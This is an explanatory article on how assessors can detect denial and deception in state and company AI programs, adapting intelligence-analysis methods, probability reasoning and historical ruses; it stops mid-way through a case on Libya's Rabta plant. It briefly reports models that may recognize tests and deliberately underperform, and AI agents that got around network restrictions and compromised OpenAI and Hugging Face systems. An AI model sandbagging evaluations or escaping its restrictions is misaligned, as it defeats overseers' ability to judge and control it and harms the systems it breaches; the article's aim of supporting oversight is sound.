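# Detecting denial and deception in national and corporate AI programs

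## Denial, deception and the assessors of AI

A state, company or other organization can use denial and deception to keep outsiders from an accurate picture of what it is doing. Denial is meant to stop others from collecting information, through secrecy, concealment or refusal of access. Deception leads others to a false belief by giving them information that is false, misleading, or true but selective. Intelligence services study the two together, and deception analysis is the systematic search for either one in the evidence behind a judgment. Much of its method comes from Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who wrote about the mental habits that deceivers exploit, and Barton Whaley, a political scientist who collected historical cases of surprise and deception.

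These methods matter for artificial intelligence because a few organizations know far more about the most capable systems than anyone outside them. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not they have been released. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body, reported in July 2026 that private firms had produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, and that 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States and 15% in China. The subject of an assessment is the state or company whose AI program is being examined. The assessor is the person or body, usually international, that must judge the program's capabilities and risks.

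### What the definitions cover

*The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (Bruce, 2020), a history of American counter-deception units by an analyst who worked in them, defines denial as activities and programs designed to impair or neutralize intelligence collection. It defines deception as the manipulation of collection, analysis or public opinion by putting "false, misleading, or even true but tailored information" into the channels that analysts read, to influence the judgments of analysts or the people they serve. These channels include open sources such as social media.

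The phrase "true but tailored" matters most for AI. Suppose a developer runs twenty tests for dangerous abilities, gets alarming results on three, and publishes the other seventeen accurately and in full. The document contains nothing false, but it will still give readers the wrong idea of the model. Or suppose a company correctly states that its public model cannot carry out a cyberattack unaided, while a stronger model on its own servers can. An assessor who only checks whether each statement is true will miss both cases.

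Taken literally, Bruce's definition is too broad for this purpose, because every press release is meant to influence somebody's judgment. *Strategic Denial and Deception* (Godson and Wirtz, 2000) defines deception more narrowly, as an effort to make an adversary believe something that is not true. The definition at the start of this section covers the same range of material as Bruce's but adds Godson and Wirtz's requirement of a false belief.

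Godson and Wirtz also explained why denial and deception usually go together. To sustain a false story, the deceiver has to hide the true one, and can then fill the gap with leaks, planted information or decoys. In one of Bruce's cases, the Soviet Union did both. It built wartime command bunkers for its leaders deep underground near Moscow, which was denial, and made the sites look like research and development facilities, which was deception. American analysts studying satellite photographs therefore mistook the sites for ordinary facilities. US Air Force analysts worked out the real purpose only in the early 1980s, when they had ten years of imagery to compare.

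A channel is any route by which information reaches the assessor, such as a company report, a test, a leak or a satellite image. Godson and Wirtz listed the news media, diplomatic meetings, academic exchanges and business travel, and observed that such contacts are useful to a deceiver when the information seems to come out by accident. An engineer's seemingly unguarded remark at a conference would be an AI equivalent. A channel is controlled if the subject can choose, alter or withhold its content. Most of what outsiders know about frontier AI comes through controlled channels.

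### What falls outside them

Ordinary trade secrecy can leave an assessor without the same information as denial would. A trade secret is technically a small act of denial against competitors, but the kind that should worry an assessor is aimed at the assessor, or at the public and governments who rely on the assessment. A rough test is whether the subject would show the material in confidence to someone with no commercial interest in it. The test is imperfect because a company with nothing to hide may still fear a leak.

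Honest error can look exactly like deliberate exaggeration. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described how a model can memorize the published answers to a test during training, without anyone intending it, so that its score overstates what it can do on similar new questions. A developer who reports that score in good faith has made a mistake, but a deceptive developer could report the same score after deliberately training the model on the answers.

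In self-deception, the false belief starts with the person who holds it. Managers who want their model to be safe may interpret ambiguous test results favorably and sincerely report that it is safe. Assessors are also prone to self-deception, and Godson and Wirtz advised anyone planning a deception to consider the target's readiness to deceive itself. Optimism is milder than self-deception. A chief executive who sincerely predicts a breakthrough within the year has not deceived anyone if it does not happen.

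Deception differs from all of these in what people inside the subject knew and intended. An outside assessor cannot observe that and has to infer it, usually from evidence that fits more than one explanation.

### Hiding, exaggerating and playing down

A government or company can deliberately mislead assessors about its AI in three ways. It can hide a capability so that assessors never learn it exists. For example, a laboratory might train a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software, use it in-house, and talk publicly only about its weaker product. It can exaggerate a capability, as when a company shows investors an AI agent that seems to finish a week of office work alone while employees off-screen correct its mistakes. Or it can play down a capability, so that assessors know about it but think it is weaker than it is. For example, a developer might instruct its model to answer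 badly whenever a tester asks about dangerous pathogens.

The last example resembles a warning from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which wrote that models may recognize when they are being tested and could then reduce their performance on assessments of dangerous capabilities, either because humans had instructed them to or by their own choice. If a model does so by its own choice, the developer may be as badly misled as the assessor. The test result would look the same as if humans had instructed the model, but it would not be evidence that the company is dishonest.

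States and companies have reasons for all three distortions, and one subject may exaggerate something to investors while playing it down to regulators. They also withhold a great deal without distorting anything. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, two American developers of frontier models, published a *Joint statement on recent advances in cryptography*. The companies wrote that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, and wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact timelines of discovery.

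This is openly declared denial, apparently aimed at attackers. It involves no deception about the gap itself, because readers learn that a finding exists and roughly what is missing from the account. But assessors need dates to work out how fast unreleased models are improving, or how long developers hold a result before announcing it, and the companies gave only "in recent months". Outsiders also cannot check from the statement whether the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, as the companies assured them. They have slightly more evidence that the findings exist because, according to the companies, the US government had referred to the discoveries in an announcement three days earlier.

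### Who assesses AI, and what they may demand

The most widely backed assessment is the International AI Safety Report, a series chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the UK government, 100 experts contributed to the first edition, in January 2025, with an advisory panel of representatives from 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD. The report synthesizes existing literature and makes no policy recommendations. Its principles and procedures require the writers to acknowledge where and why experts disagree. The UK AI Security Institute provides the secretariat for the current edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The writers can ask developers for information but have no legal power to obtain it.

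The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer and has a firmer legal basis, but no more power over developers. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the panel, provides for 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two from any one country or affiliation. They synthesize and analyze existing research and may consult outside experts informally. The resolution gives them no right to inspect a laboratory, test a model or demand a document, and it limits the panel to the non-military domain, so a state's military AI is outside its mandate. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel nonetheless describes it as an early-warning system that helps distinguish "between hype and reality", a difficult task for a body that cannot compel disclosure.

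National institutes have closer access to the models. The Next Web reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, had completed more than 40 evaluations by 2026, including some of systems that developers never released. Developers frequently submit versions with reduced safety guardrails so that testers can check whether the models can help with biological weapons or automated cyberattacks. This access depends on the developers' consent. The website Live in the Future reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026, joining Anthropic and OpenAI, which had signed in August 2024. Britain founded its own institute in 2023 without statutory powers over developers, and it also tests models by agreement.

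The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the exception. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documentation and further information. If that is not enough, or if the Office wants to investigate a risk to the Union as a whole, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself, through its programming interface or even its source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

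These powers have limits that a determined subject could exploit. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which leaves room for argument about whether it covers models that a company keeps in-house. It also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The Commission must protect the trade secrets it obtains, so an international assessor may never see the information available to the AI Office.

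### Why most of them see what subjects choose to show

Apart from the AI Office, these bodies depend on the goodwill of the organizations they assess. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that some disclosures are mandatory, but that government experts mainly receive the testing data developers choose to share, and that developers themselves have largely designed the methods of safety evaluation. Developers also set the thresholds at which they restrict a model's release, and nobody outside verifies those thresholds in a standard way. Some promising techniques, such as reading a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, need deeper access than outsiders normally have to a closed model.

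Even in CAISI's guardrail-free testing, the developer submits the model, and however thoroughly the testers examine it, they learn nothing about a stronger model the developer withheld. Other assessors learn little about the results. In August 2026, *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026) criticized the US government for keeping its new testing framework from the public. Only the participating companies know the details, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, and the government does not publish its evaluations either.

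The UN panel's first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published in September 2026, shows what an assessor can do from this position. It concerned an incident earlier that year in which AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of both OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The panel used disclosures by both companies, wider research, and an investigation by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. METR's investigation is the most valuable of these sources for detecting deception, provided that METR could choose what to look at.

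Another difficulty is that bodies synthesizing the same literature also read each other. When the panel wrote that assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill, it cited the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the panel. The claim is probably right, but its appearance in both places does not count as two independent confirmations. The same is true of any developer's figure that both repeat.

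In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded that states could verify rules on AI development in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of their schemes would need special-purpose hardware in those data centers and a separate data center that the parties had jointly verified. Until such infrastructure exists, assessors have to work with incomplete evidence.

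### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence should move a judgment. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Suppose a developer stops publishing its results on a test of hacking ability. It may be hiding a jump in the score, or the test may have become too easy to be useful. Say, with invented figures, that the silence has a probability of 0.6 if the developer is hiding something and 0.2 if it is not, and that the assessor began with odds of 1 to 9 on hiding:

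Likelihood ratio: 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3

Odds on hiding: 1 to 9 before, 3 to 9 after (a probability of 10% becomes 25%)

If a developer would issue a reassuring statement whether or not it was true, the statement has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely changes the odds.

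## How deceptions are built and what gives them away

An assessor needs some idea of how people deceive to judge how probable a piece of evidence would be if the subject were deceiving. J. Bowyer Bell, a scholar of insurgency, and Barton Whaley worked on a general theory of deception. Historians had described plenty of military ruses, but the two men concluded that only magicians had looked closely at how deception works. *Cheating and Deception* (Bell and Whaley, 1982) argues that every deception hides something real and shows something false, although one may be much more obvious than the other.

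The British capture of Quebec in 1759 involved both denial and deception. The French commander, Montcalm, had deployed his army in front of the city because he thought the high bluff behind it protected him. British scouts found a difficult goat trail up the bluff, and General James Wolfe took his army up it. Montcalm was not watching that side, so the attack stayed hidden. The soldiers at the front of the column spoke French to the few guards they met, who mistook them for a friendly party.

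### Six methods

Bell and Whaley's theory divides deception into hiding the real (by masking, repackaging or dazzling) and showing the false (by mimicking, inventing or decoying).

Masking hides something so that the target doesn't notice it. In May 1862, during the American Civil War, a Union cavalry regiment was chasing Confederate infantry up a road in Virginia when it rode into the world's first minefield. The Confederate general Gabriel Rains had just invented the land mine and had buried four of them in the road. A government could mask an AI project by giving it no name or budget line of its own and training the model on computers rented in ordinary commercial data centers.

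In repackaging, the target sees the thing but takes it for something else. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a study for the CIA, describes how Germany did this before it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. Germany could not conceal an army massing on the border, so it made the build-up look like an exercise connected with the invasion of Britain. Similarly, a state that built a computing cluster to train models for cyberattacks could call it a weather-forecasting center.

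A deceiver can also dazzle, which means letting observers know that something exists but giving them so much confusing detail that they cannot work out its size, strength or position. Napoleon continually renamed and reshuffled his units so that his enemies could not tell what they were facing. An AI company might release dozens of models under changing names and report each one's results on a different set of tests. Outsiders would have plenty of information and still not know which model was the strongest.

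Mimicking means making one thing imitate another. In 1901 Frederick Funston, an American colonel fighting a rebellion in the Philippines, dressed 85 loyal Filipino soldiers as guerrillas, and he and four other American officers posed as their prisoners. He sent the rebel leader, Emilio Aguinaldo, a message on captured stationery with a forged signature, saying that reinforcements were coming. Aguinaldo sent back directions, and Funston's men walked into his headquarters and arrested him. A company with a poor AI model could similarly pass its customers' questions to a competitor's model in secret and present the answers as its own.

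Inventing creates something with no real counterpart. When the Venetians besieged Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, in 1171, they put up a cardboard fort where it seemed to threaten the defenders. A state could announce a national AI supercomputer it had never built, naming a director and releasing photographs.

Decoying draws the target's attention to the wrong place. During his advance on Atlanta in 1864, the Union general William Sherman depended on a single railway line for supplies, so the Confederates knew roughly where he would come. But he could threaten them on one side of the line and attack on the other, and he surprised them in every engagement except one. An AI company might similarly invite inspectors to an impressive robotics laboratory while a small software team they never ask to meet does the company's most important work.

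The categories overlap. Funston's ruse can be classed as repackaging his soldiers or as imitating guerrillas, depending on whether one considers what he hid or what Aguinaldo saw. The overlap matters little in practice, because the theory is mainly useful for prompting an assessor who has found one half of a deception to look for the other. Whaley (1969), in *Stratagem*, an earlier study of deception in war, complained that intelligence analysts did not do this. When they discovered that a tank or gun was a dummy, they removed it from their maps. They never plotted the dummies, although the pattern might have revealed what the enemy wanted them to believe.

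Whaley also made a rough count of the ruses in his cases. Feints were the most common, with 49, followed by hidden installations with 47 and dummy installations with 44. He counted 30 uses of planted rumors, 20 of press leaks and public announcements, and 14 of diplomatic negotiations. All the press ruses and all but one of the diplomatic ones were part of large, strategic operations. A state or company that wanted to mislead the world about its AI would probably rely more on press and diplomatic ruses than on dummy buildings.

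### Confusing the target or convincing it

Daniel and colleagues distinguished two kinds of deception by their effect on the target. Ambiguity-increasing deception leaves the target unsure what to believe, while misleading deception reduces uncertainty by making one wrong answer look attractive. Whaley preferred misleading deception and wrote that the ultimate goal was to make the enemy "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong".

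The Allies used both in the Second World War. Under a plan called Bodyguard, they threatened invasions of Scandinavia, western and southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean, which helped persuade Hitler to keep forces in Norway and the Balkans that he needed in France. Under Fortitude South, they tried to convince the Germans that the Normandy landings of June 1944 were only a prelude to a larger invasion near Calais. They simulated an army in southeast England and supported the story with agents' reports, rumors and bombing. Powerful German forces waited near Calais for six weeks after the landings.

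Even Fortitude South only partly convinced its targets. Before the landings, Hitler and most of his generals thought Calais the most likely site but still considered others. Daniel and colleagues placed the operation about three-quarters of the way from pure confusion to pure misdirection. They thought that deceivers usually aim to mislead, because the rewards are greater, but often only confuse the target when it puts off a decision or prepares for several possibilities.

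A state that only wants its rivals to be unsure about its AI should therefore choose ambiguity-increasing deception, which does not require anyone to believe a particular story. A few contradictory hints and a lot of secrecy may be enough, provided that the possibilities they raise are plausible and too important for rivals to ignore. A true leak does less damage to this kind of deception than to a single false story, because outsiders hear it as one more claim among several.

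A deception doesn't need to raise many possibilities either. Whaley reasoned that an enemy with no other information will guess right every time if there is one plausible answer, half the time if there are two, and a third of the time if there are three. Going from three to nine raises the chance of a wrong guess from 67% to 89%, but he did not think this gain was worth the extra work, since planning the deception and keeping it supplied with false evidence would take at least three times as much effort.

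However, ambiguity about a program's strength may lead rivals to prepare for the worst and speed up their own programs. A state that wants its rivals to slow down has to persuade them that it is behind, which is a misleading deception and much harder to sustain than ambiguity.

Misleading deception is easier to test than the ambiguity-increasing kind because it includes a definite claim that evidence can contradict. When deception increases ambiguity, an assessor who reports that the program's capabilities are uncertain will be correct, but that is the result the deceiver wanted. Uncertainty is also weak evidence of deception. Daniel and colleagues pointed out that missing data, fast-moving events and delays in analysis make an adversary's intentions hard to read anyway, and all of these are common in AI.

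### Whaley's 68 cases

Whaley began his study to test a rival theory from Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. She had argued that warnings of an attack get lost among irrelevant information, and that analysts can pick them out only in hindsight. Whaley wanted to know how often this explained military surprise, and how often the attacker had deliberately created the confusion.

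He examined 168 military operations from 16 wars between 1914 and 1968. The most important group was the 68 operations that involved strategic surprise, strategic deception or both. The rest were 47 examples from smaller-scale fighting and 53 operations with neither, which he used for comparison. He defined deception by what the attacker intended and surprise by what happened to the victim, so neither implied the other.

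Of the 68 cases, 50 involved both deception and surprise, 11 involved surprise alone, and 7 involved deception that failed to produce surprise. Attackers who tried deception achieved surprise in 50 of 57 cases, or 88%. Later summaries of the study often give 91%, which is also defensible but counts two more cases as successes. Both concern Hitler's planned invasion of Britain, where Whaley judged that the deception had succeeded although no attack followed.

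Whaley's chapter of results gives no count of how many deceptions exploited something the target already believed, so the figure of 79% that also circulates with the study should not be quoted as one of his published findings. He did think the best deceptions worked this way, and he listed preconceptions among the main causes of surprise.

Whaley found no case in which the attacker kept the operation completely secret. There was always some more or less specific warning, but the victims were usually surprised anyway. Stalin expected Germany to issue an ultimatum before attacking, and the German deception encouraged him to keep waiting for one. Whaley also looked at ten sets of war plans that had fallen into enemy hands, and found that genuine secrets could reach a victim without doing any good.

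Even skilled deceivers could be fooled. The British became the most methodical deceivers of the war, yet by Whaley's estimate they kept about 25 divisions at home for some 18 months to meet a German invasion that Hitler no longer intended. Deception also required few people. Whaley estimated that the deceptions around the Normandy invasion needed perhaps 2,000 people in total, many of them part-time.

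Daniel and colleagues argued that a deception should count as successful only if the deceiver benefits from what the target does. Whaley's casualty figures give some idea of that benefit in battle. After excluding the most extreme battles, he found that attackers who achieved surprise with deception inflicted an average of 6.3 casualties for each one they suffered. The average was 2.0 for attackers who achieved surprise without deception and 1.1 for those who had neither surprise nor deception.

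The reliability of the 88% depends on how Whaley compiled his list of cases. He included those "known to me" from official histories and other published accounts. He thought the list was nearly complete, but in an introduction to the 2007 reprint he explained that only six of the cases were already labeled as deceptions when he found them. About halfway through the research, he made it a rule to look closely for deception whenever a source reported surprise.

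This rule is sensible for finding successful deceptions but poor for measuring how often deception succeeds. If an attacker tried to deceive but surprised nobody, historians had less reason to mention the attempt and Whaley had less reason to look for it. If he missed 20 such failures, the success rate would be 50 out of 77, or 65%. Counting undetected deceptions would raise the rate. Some of the 11 surprises without deception may have been deceptions that nobody recognized, and other undetected deceptions may be missing from the list.

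Whaley admitted that counts like these cannot prove that deception caused the surprise, since generals who think of deceiving the enemy may simply be better generals. The figures also don't measure how common deception is. Deception appears in 57 of the 68 cases partly because the list excluded operations with neither deception nor surprise. An assessor who used that proportion as the starting probability that an AI company is lying would be making a serious mistake.

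Applying the study to AI raises another problem. An invasion soon reveals what the attacker was planning, and historians can usually read both sides' documents a few decades later, but a company that exaggerates its model's abilities may never be exposed. The safest conclusion from the 68 cases is that a determined deceiver usually has a good chance of succeeding, even against an experienced target who has received warnings.

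### Why a false picture is hard to keep consistent

Assessors nonetheless have some hope of spotting a fake. R. V. Jones, a physicist in British scientific intelligence during the Second World War, argued that any fake must differ from the original somewhere, because an imitation identical in every respect would be the original. Whaley read Jones's papers in 1970 and credited them with showing him how much might be done to detect deception. Their shared idea is often called the incongruity principle. An incongruity is a mismatch between what the assessor observes and what the assessor would observe if the subject's account were true.

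A state that calls its cyberattack cluster a weather-forecasting center might avoid suspicion over the building's size and electricity use, because weather forecasting needs powerful computers. But outsiders would also expect the center to hire meteorologists, buy weather data and produce forecasts, and not to recruit many specialists in breaking into software. To keep up the story, the state has to hide signs of the center's real work and supply signs of forecasting in every channel that outsiders might examine.

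Falsifying some of these channels would harm the subject, which needs them for its own purposes. Whaley observed that Soviet and Chinese newspapers carried policy guidance to officials, so their governments could not fill them with false information without misleading their own people. Similarly, a laboratory that misdescribes the work in a job advertisement will attract the wrong applicants. Deception is therefore less likely in such channels, but still possible. In 1941 and 1942, the Nazi propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, briefly used the German press and radio to support major military deceptions.

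The benefit of checking several channels can be calculated. Suppose, with an invented figure, that a deceiver has a 30% chance of making a slip in any one channel, and that the assessor can examine five channels in which slips occur independently:

Chance of no slip in any of them: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7^5 ≈ 0.17

Chance of at least one slip: 1 − 0.17 = 0.83, or 83%

The chance is 30% with one channel, 51% with two, and 66% with three. Each new channel raises it by less than the one before.

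The figure falls when channels share a source. A company's technical report, an interview with its chief executive and a newspaper article based on a company briefing may all share one. If all five channels repeat one carefully prepared account, checking the other four adds nothing, and the chance of a slip remains 30%. If three repeat the same account and the other two are independent, the assessor effectively has three channels.

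A subtler kind of dependence arises when one team prepares every channel. Suppose the assessor thinks the team is equally likely to be careful, with a 5% chance of a slip in each channel, or careless, with a 55% chance. The chance of a slip in any single channel still averages 30%. But over five channels, a careful team has only a 23% chance of slipping at least once and a careless team has a 98% chance, an average of 60%.

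| How the five channels are related | Chance of at least one slip |
|---|---|
| All independent | 83% |
| Three repeat one account, two are independent | 66% |
| One team prepares all five and may be careful or careless | 60% |
| All repeat one account | 30% |

The third row is worrying because the average doesn't show the careful team, which an assessor most needs to catch. Adding channels helps less against such a team unless some of them are outside its control.

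A slip also helps only if the assessor notices it. If the assessor recognizes only half the slips, the chance of catching at least one in five independent channels falls from 83% to 56%. Whaley's own data suggest that this is a real difficulty. The share of deceptions that failed to produce any surprise was about 6% both for those that used one to four kinds of ruse and for those that used five to eight. If more ruses only meant more chances to be caught, the second group should have failed more often. The more elaborate deceptions also tended to produce more complete surprise, probably because the victims took agreement between several channels as confirmation. Although the data are rough and may, here too, be missing failed attempts, they are a reason not to assume that a complicated deception will expose itself.

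Honest subjects also produce mismatches, through outdated web pages, clerical errors and poor communication between departments. If an honest subject has a 10% chance of a mismatch in each of the five channels, at least one will appear in 41% of honest cases. Finding at least one therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 0.83 ÷ 0.41, or about 2. Finding three or more is much stronger evidence, with a probability of about 16% if the subject is deceiving and 0.9% if it is honest, a likelihood ratio of about 19. This calculation also assumes that the channels are independent.

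## The checklists for suspecting deception

Honest subjects produce mismatches too, so an assessor has to decide which reports to check for deception and what to look for. American intelligence analysts have four checklists for this: motive, opportunity and means (MOM), past opposition practices (POP), manipulability of sources (MOSES) and evaluation of evidence (EVE). They appear in a 2010 textbook by Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson. *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021) reproduces them.

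### Who devised them, and what Heuer recommended

Pherson probably devised the checklists, though people often credit them to Heuer. The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection*, a blog article, credits them to Pherson and traces them to his *Handbook of Analytic Tools & Techniques*. A blog is weak evidence of authorship, but Heuer's early work is consistent with the attribution. *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer 1981) discusses at length how to detect deception and proposes no such lists. The confusion is understandable because the textbook carries both names and Heuer knew the subject well. According to the CIA's *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, one of his last assignments in the United States was to research and teach counterintelligence and the deception practices of opposing services.

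In 1981, Heuer mainly advised analysts to write down several explanations, some involving deception and some not, and to work out what they would expect to observe under each. He thought analysts usually asked whether a piece of evidence fitted the explanation they already favored, and overlooked that it might fit the others equally well. He wanted them to judge evidence by how well it distinguished between the explanations, which is what the likelihood ratio measures. He also recommended appointing a devil's advocate to argue for deception. For problems too large for one analyst, he suggested a permanent counterdeception staff.

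He doubted that telling analysts to be more alert would help. An alert analyst distrusts all the evidence a little more, and so relies more on existing beliefs. If the deceiver's story was designed to fit those beliefs, the analyst will probably throw out the true reports because they look odd. The checklists at least direct an analyst's suspicion to particular questions. Heuer and Pherson recommend using the answers as evidence in a formal comparison of hypotheses.

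### When to run them

Heuer and Pherson advise analysts to consider deception when accepting a report would overturn a key assumption or judgment. If assessors believed that a country's best models were a year behind the leaders, for example, a leaked test score showing that it had caught up would be a reason to use the checklists. A conclusion that depends on a single source would be another, as when the only evidence that a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon is the developer's own test. The checklists also apply when a subject may have much to gain if people believe a report at a critical moment. For example, a company might publish reassuring safety results a week before a parliament votes on a law to restrict its models.

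The checklists also include sources of doubtful authenticity, reports that would lead a government to spend or divert large resources, subjects with a history of deception, and subjects that can find out how their information is being received. Together, these conditions cover nearly everything an AI assessor reads. Most assessors publish their conclusions, so almost any subject can learn whether they believed it. An assessor with limited time should therefore start with the claims that would change the overall judgment if false.

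The checklists are best used before a report has made an impression. Heuer described an experiment in which people tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fictitious ones and received invented scores. Even after the experimenters explained that the scores meant nothing, participants still believed they were good or bad at the task. Similarly, an assessor who discovers that a leaked document was planted may still half believe its contents. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a manual for American military analysts, recommends checking sources during the first full review of the information, because bias can form during any delay. It also warns that analysts too often leave denial and deception to a separate review.

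### Motive, opportunity and means

The tables in this section paraphrase the questions and adapt each one to a state and to a company.

| General question | For a state | For a company |
|---|---|---|
| Motive: what are the subject's goals, and would a false belief serve them? | Would it gain if rivals thought its models were weaker or stronger than they are? | Would it gain if investors, customers or regulators believed this claim? |
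| Channels: how can it get information to the assessor? | Which ministries, state media and scientific delegations repeat its account? | Which reports, demonstrations, interviews and test versions does it supply? |
| Risks: what would it suffer if someone exposed the deception? | Would it lose a treaty or access to foreign chips? | Would it face fines, lawsuits or the loss of major customers? |
| Costs: would it have to give up sensitive information to be believed? | Would it have to show visitors a real military computing cluster? | Would it have to let testers use its best unreleased model? |
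| Feedback: can it find out whether the deception is working? | Do its representatives see drafts of the assessment? | Do assessors send it drafts to check for errors? |

The assessor will have to answer most of these questions alone, since a company is unlikely to explain what it would gain by lying. The costs of a deception can include real secrets, given away to make a channel credible. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that a company that admits an embarrassing fault in one model is honest about its most dangerous one.

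The Mind Collection adds the question of means, or whether the subject could produce the false evidence at all. The answer depends on the claim. Any company can leave bad results out of a report, but it would find it much harder to fake good results in tests that outsiders designed and ran on their own computers.

### Past opposition practices

| General question | For a state | For a company |
|---|---|---|
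| Has the subject deceived before? | Has it hidden or faked a weapons or technology program? | Has it published misleading test scores or staged a demonstration? |
| Does the present situation fit the pattern? | Did it also deceive before earlier inspections or negotiations? | Did it also deceive before earlier funding rounds or product launches? |
| If not, is there another precedent? | Have other states done this in a similar position? | Have competitors done this under similar pressure? |
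| If not, have circumstances changed in a way that would explain it? | Have new export controls or a military crisis given it a reason? | Has it lost its technical lead, or has a new law made candor expensive? |

Even when a subject has no record of deception, each "if not" on the list leads to another possible ground for suspicion. The subject may resemble others that deceived, may have come under new pressure, or may have deceived in the past without anyone noticing. The list therefore helps analysts generate suspicions but gives them almost no way to dismiss one.

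A bad record can also mislead an assessor. Heuer recounted that in November 1977, when Egyptian president Anwar Sadat announced a plan to visit Jerusalem, Israeli military intelligence judged that it was most likely a cover for an attack. Egypt had taken Israel by surprise four years earlier, so this list would have supported the judgment. But Sadat was sincere, and the visit led to a peace treaty.

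### Manipulability of sources

| General question | For a state | For a company |
|---|---|---|
| Could the subject control or manipulate the source? | Does this scientist need official permission to publish or travel? | Does this evaluator depend on the company for access or payment? |
| Why does the assessor consider the source reliable? | Is it because of an official title, or because someone has checked earlier statements? | Is it because of a good reputation, or because someone has reproduced earlier results? |
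| Does the source have direct access to the information? | Has this official seen the model working, or only read a summary? | Did this evaluator test the model, or only receive the company's results? |
| How good is the source's record? | Did its earlier figures for computing power prove correct? | Did its earlier accounts of unreleased models hold up after release? |

Trust in a source can survive strong evidence that the source is disloyal. During the Second World War, British intelligence tried to make the Germans distrust one of its double agents so that the others would seem more credible. According to Heuer, the Germans refused to believe that the agent was disloyal, however blatantly he behaved.

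The Defense Intelligence Agency advises analysts to judge the source separately from the information. An excellent source may openly pass on something third-hand, and a source with a poor record may occasionally have a critical fact. For example, an engineer who has always been truthful about their own team's work may only be repeating a rumor about another team's model.

Heuer and Pherson also warn about sources whose reports repeatedly look right at first but turn out to be wrong, and who give a plausible but weak excuse each time. In AI, this could be an anonymous account that keeps predicting the release of an astonishing model, then says the company changed its mind at the last minute. They recommend looking for something concrete to check, such as a document, a picture or an address, rather than relying on what someone says.

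### Evaluation of evidence

| General question | For a state | For a company |
|---|---|---|
| Is the report accurate, and has someone checked every step, including translation? | Does the original policy document support the English version? | Does the press release match the technical report and the test records? |
| Does the critical evidence check out, including the source's own source? | Who told this official that the new cluster was running? | Who ran the test on which the safety claim depends? |
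| Do different kinds of sources conflict? | Do purchasing records or satellite images contradict the official account? | Do customers' experiences or job advertisements contradict the announcement? |
| Do other sources support it? | Has anyone outside the state's control seen the cluster? | Has anyone repeated the result without the company's help? |
| Is any expected evidence missing? | If the cluster is running, where are the power supply and cooling equipment? | If the agent can do a week's work, why do no customers report it? |

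Checking each step matters because small doubts add up. Heuer observed that people tend to accept or reject a source outright, and then treat information that is 80% likely to be accurate as certain. If a conclusion requires three reports to be true, and each has an independent 80% chance, the chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

People are also bad at noticing missing evidence. Heuer cited an experiment in which one group received a full fault tree, a diagram of everything that might go wrong in a complex system, and another received an incomplete one. Even experts overlooked omissions that should have been obvious. He advised analysts to ask what they would expect to see if the enemy were carrying out a particular plan, how likely they were to be able to see it, and what to infer if they did not. Anyone assessing an AI program would do well to write down the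 answers before looking at the evidence.

### The fire at Rabta

In 1988 the United States publicly accused Libya of building a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, southwest of Tripoli. Libya maintained that the plant was for making medicines. On March 14, 1990, it claimed that a fire had destroyed the plant, according to *Libya Chemical Facilities*, a history by NTI, an American nonprofit focused on weapons of mass destruction.

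Many outsiders believed the claim at first. The Pentagon reported "massive" damage, and TIME's *Mystery Blaze At Rabta* quoted an American intelligence analyst as saying, "The plant's finished." ABC News reported the plant had burned to the ground, and the White House assumed it was no longer working, according to JTA's *Israel, U.S. Deny Role in Rabta Fire*. Libya's official news agency blamed sabotage by "hostile intelligence services" from the U.S., Israel and West Germany, according to Roanoke Times' *Libya Blames Plant Fire on U.S., Israel, W. Germany* (1990).

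An assessor who ran the checklists that week would have found a strong motive. American aircraft had bombed Tripoli and Benghazi in 1986, and the United States was pressing Libya to dismantle the plant. An Italian official later suggested that Libya had started the fire to ward off another American attack. Libya also controlled the site and its own official statements. The ruse would have taken few resources, and exposure would have done limited harm because the United States already accused Libya of lying about the plant. Press briefings in Washington could have shown Libya whether the ruse was working.

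The list of past practices would also have raised suspicion. According to NTI, the German company Imhausen-Chemie, which was central to building the plant, had moved equipment through Hong Kong under the pretense that it was for a pharmaceutical factory there.

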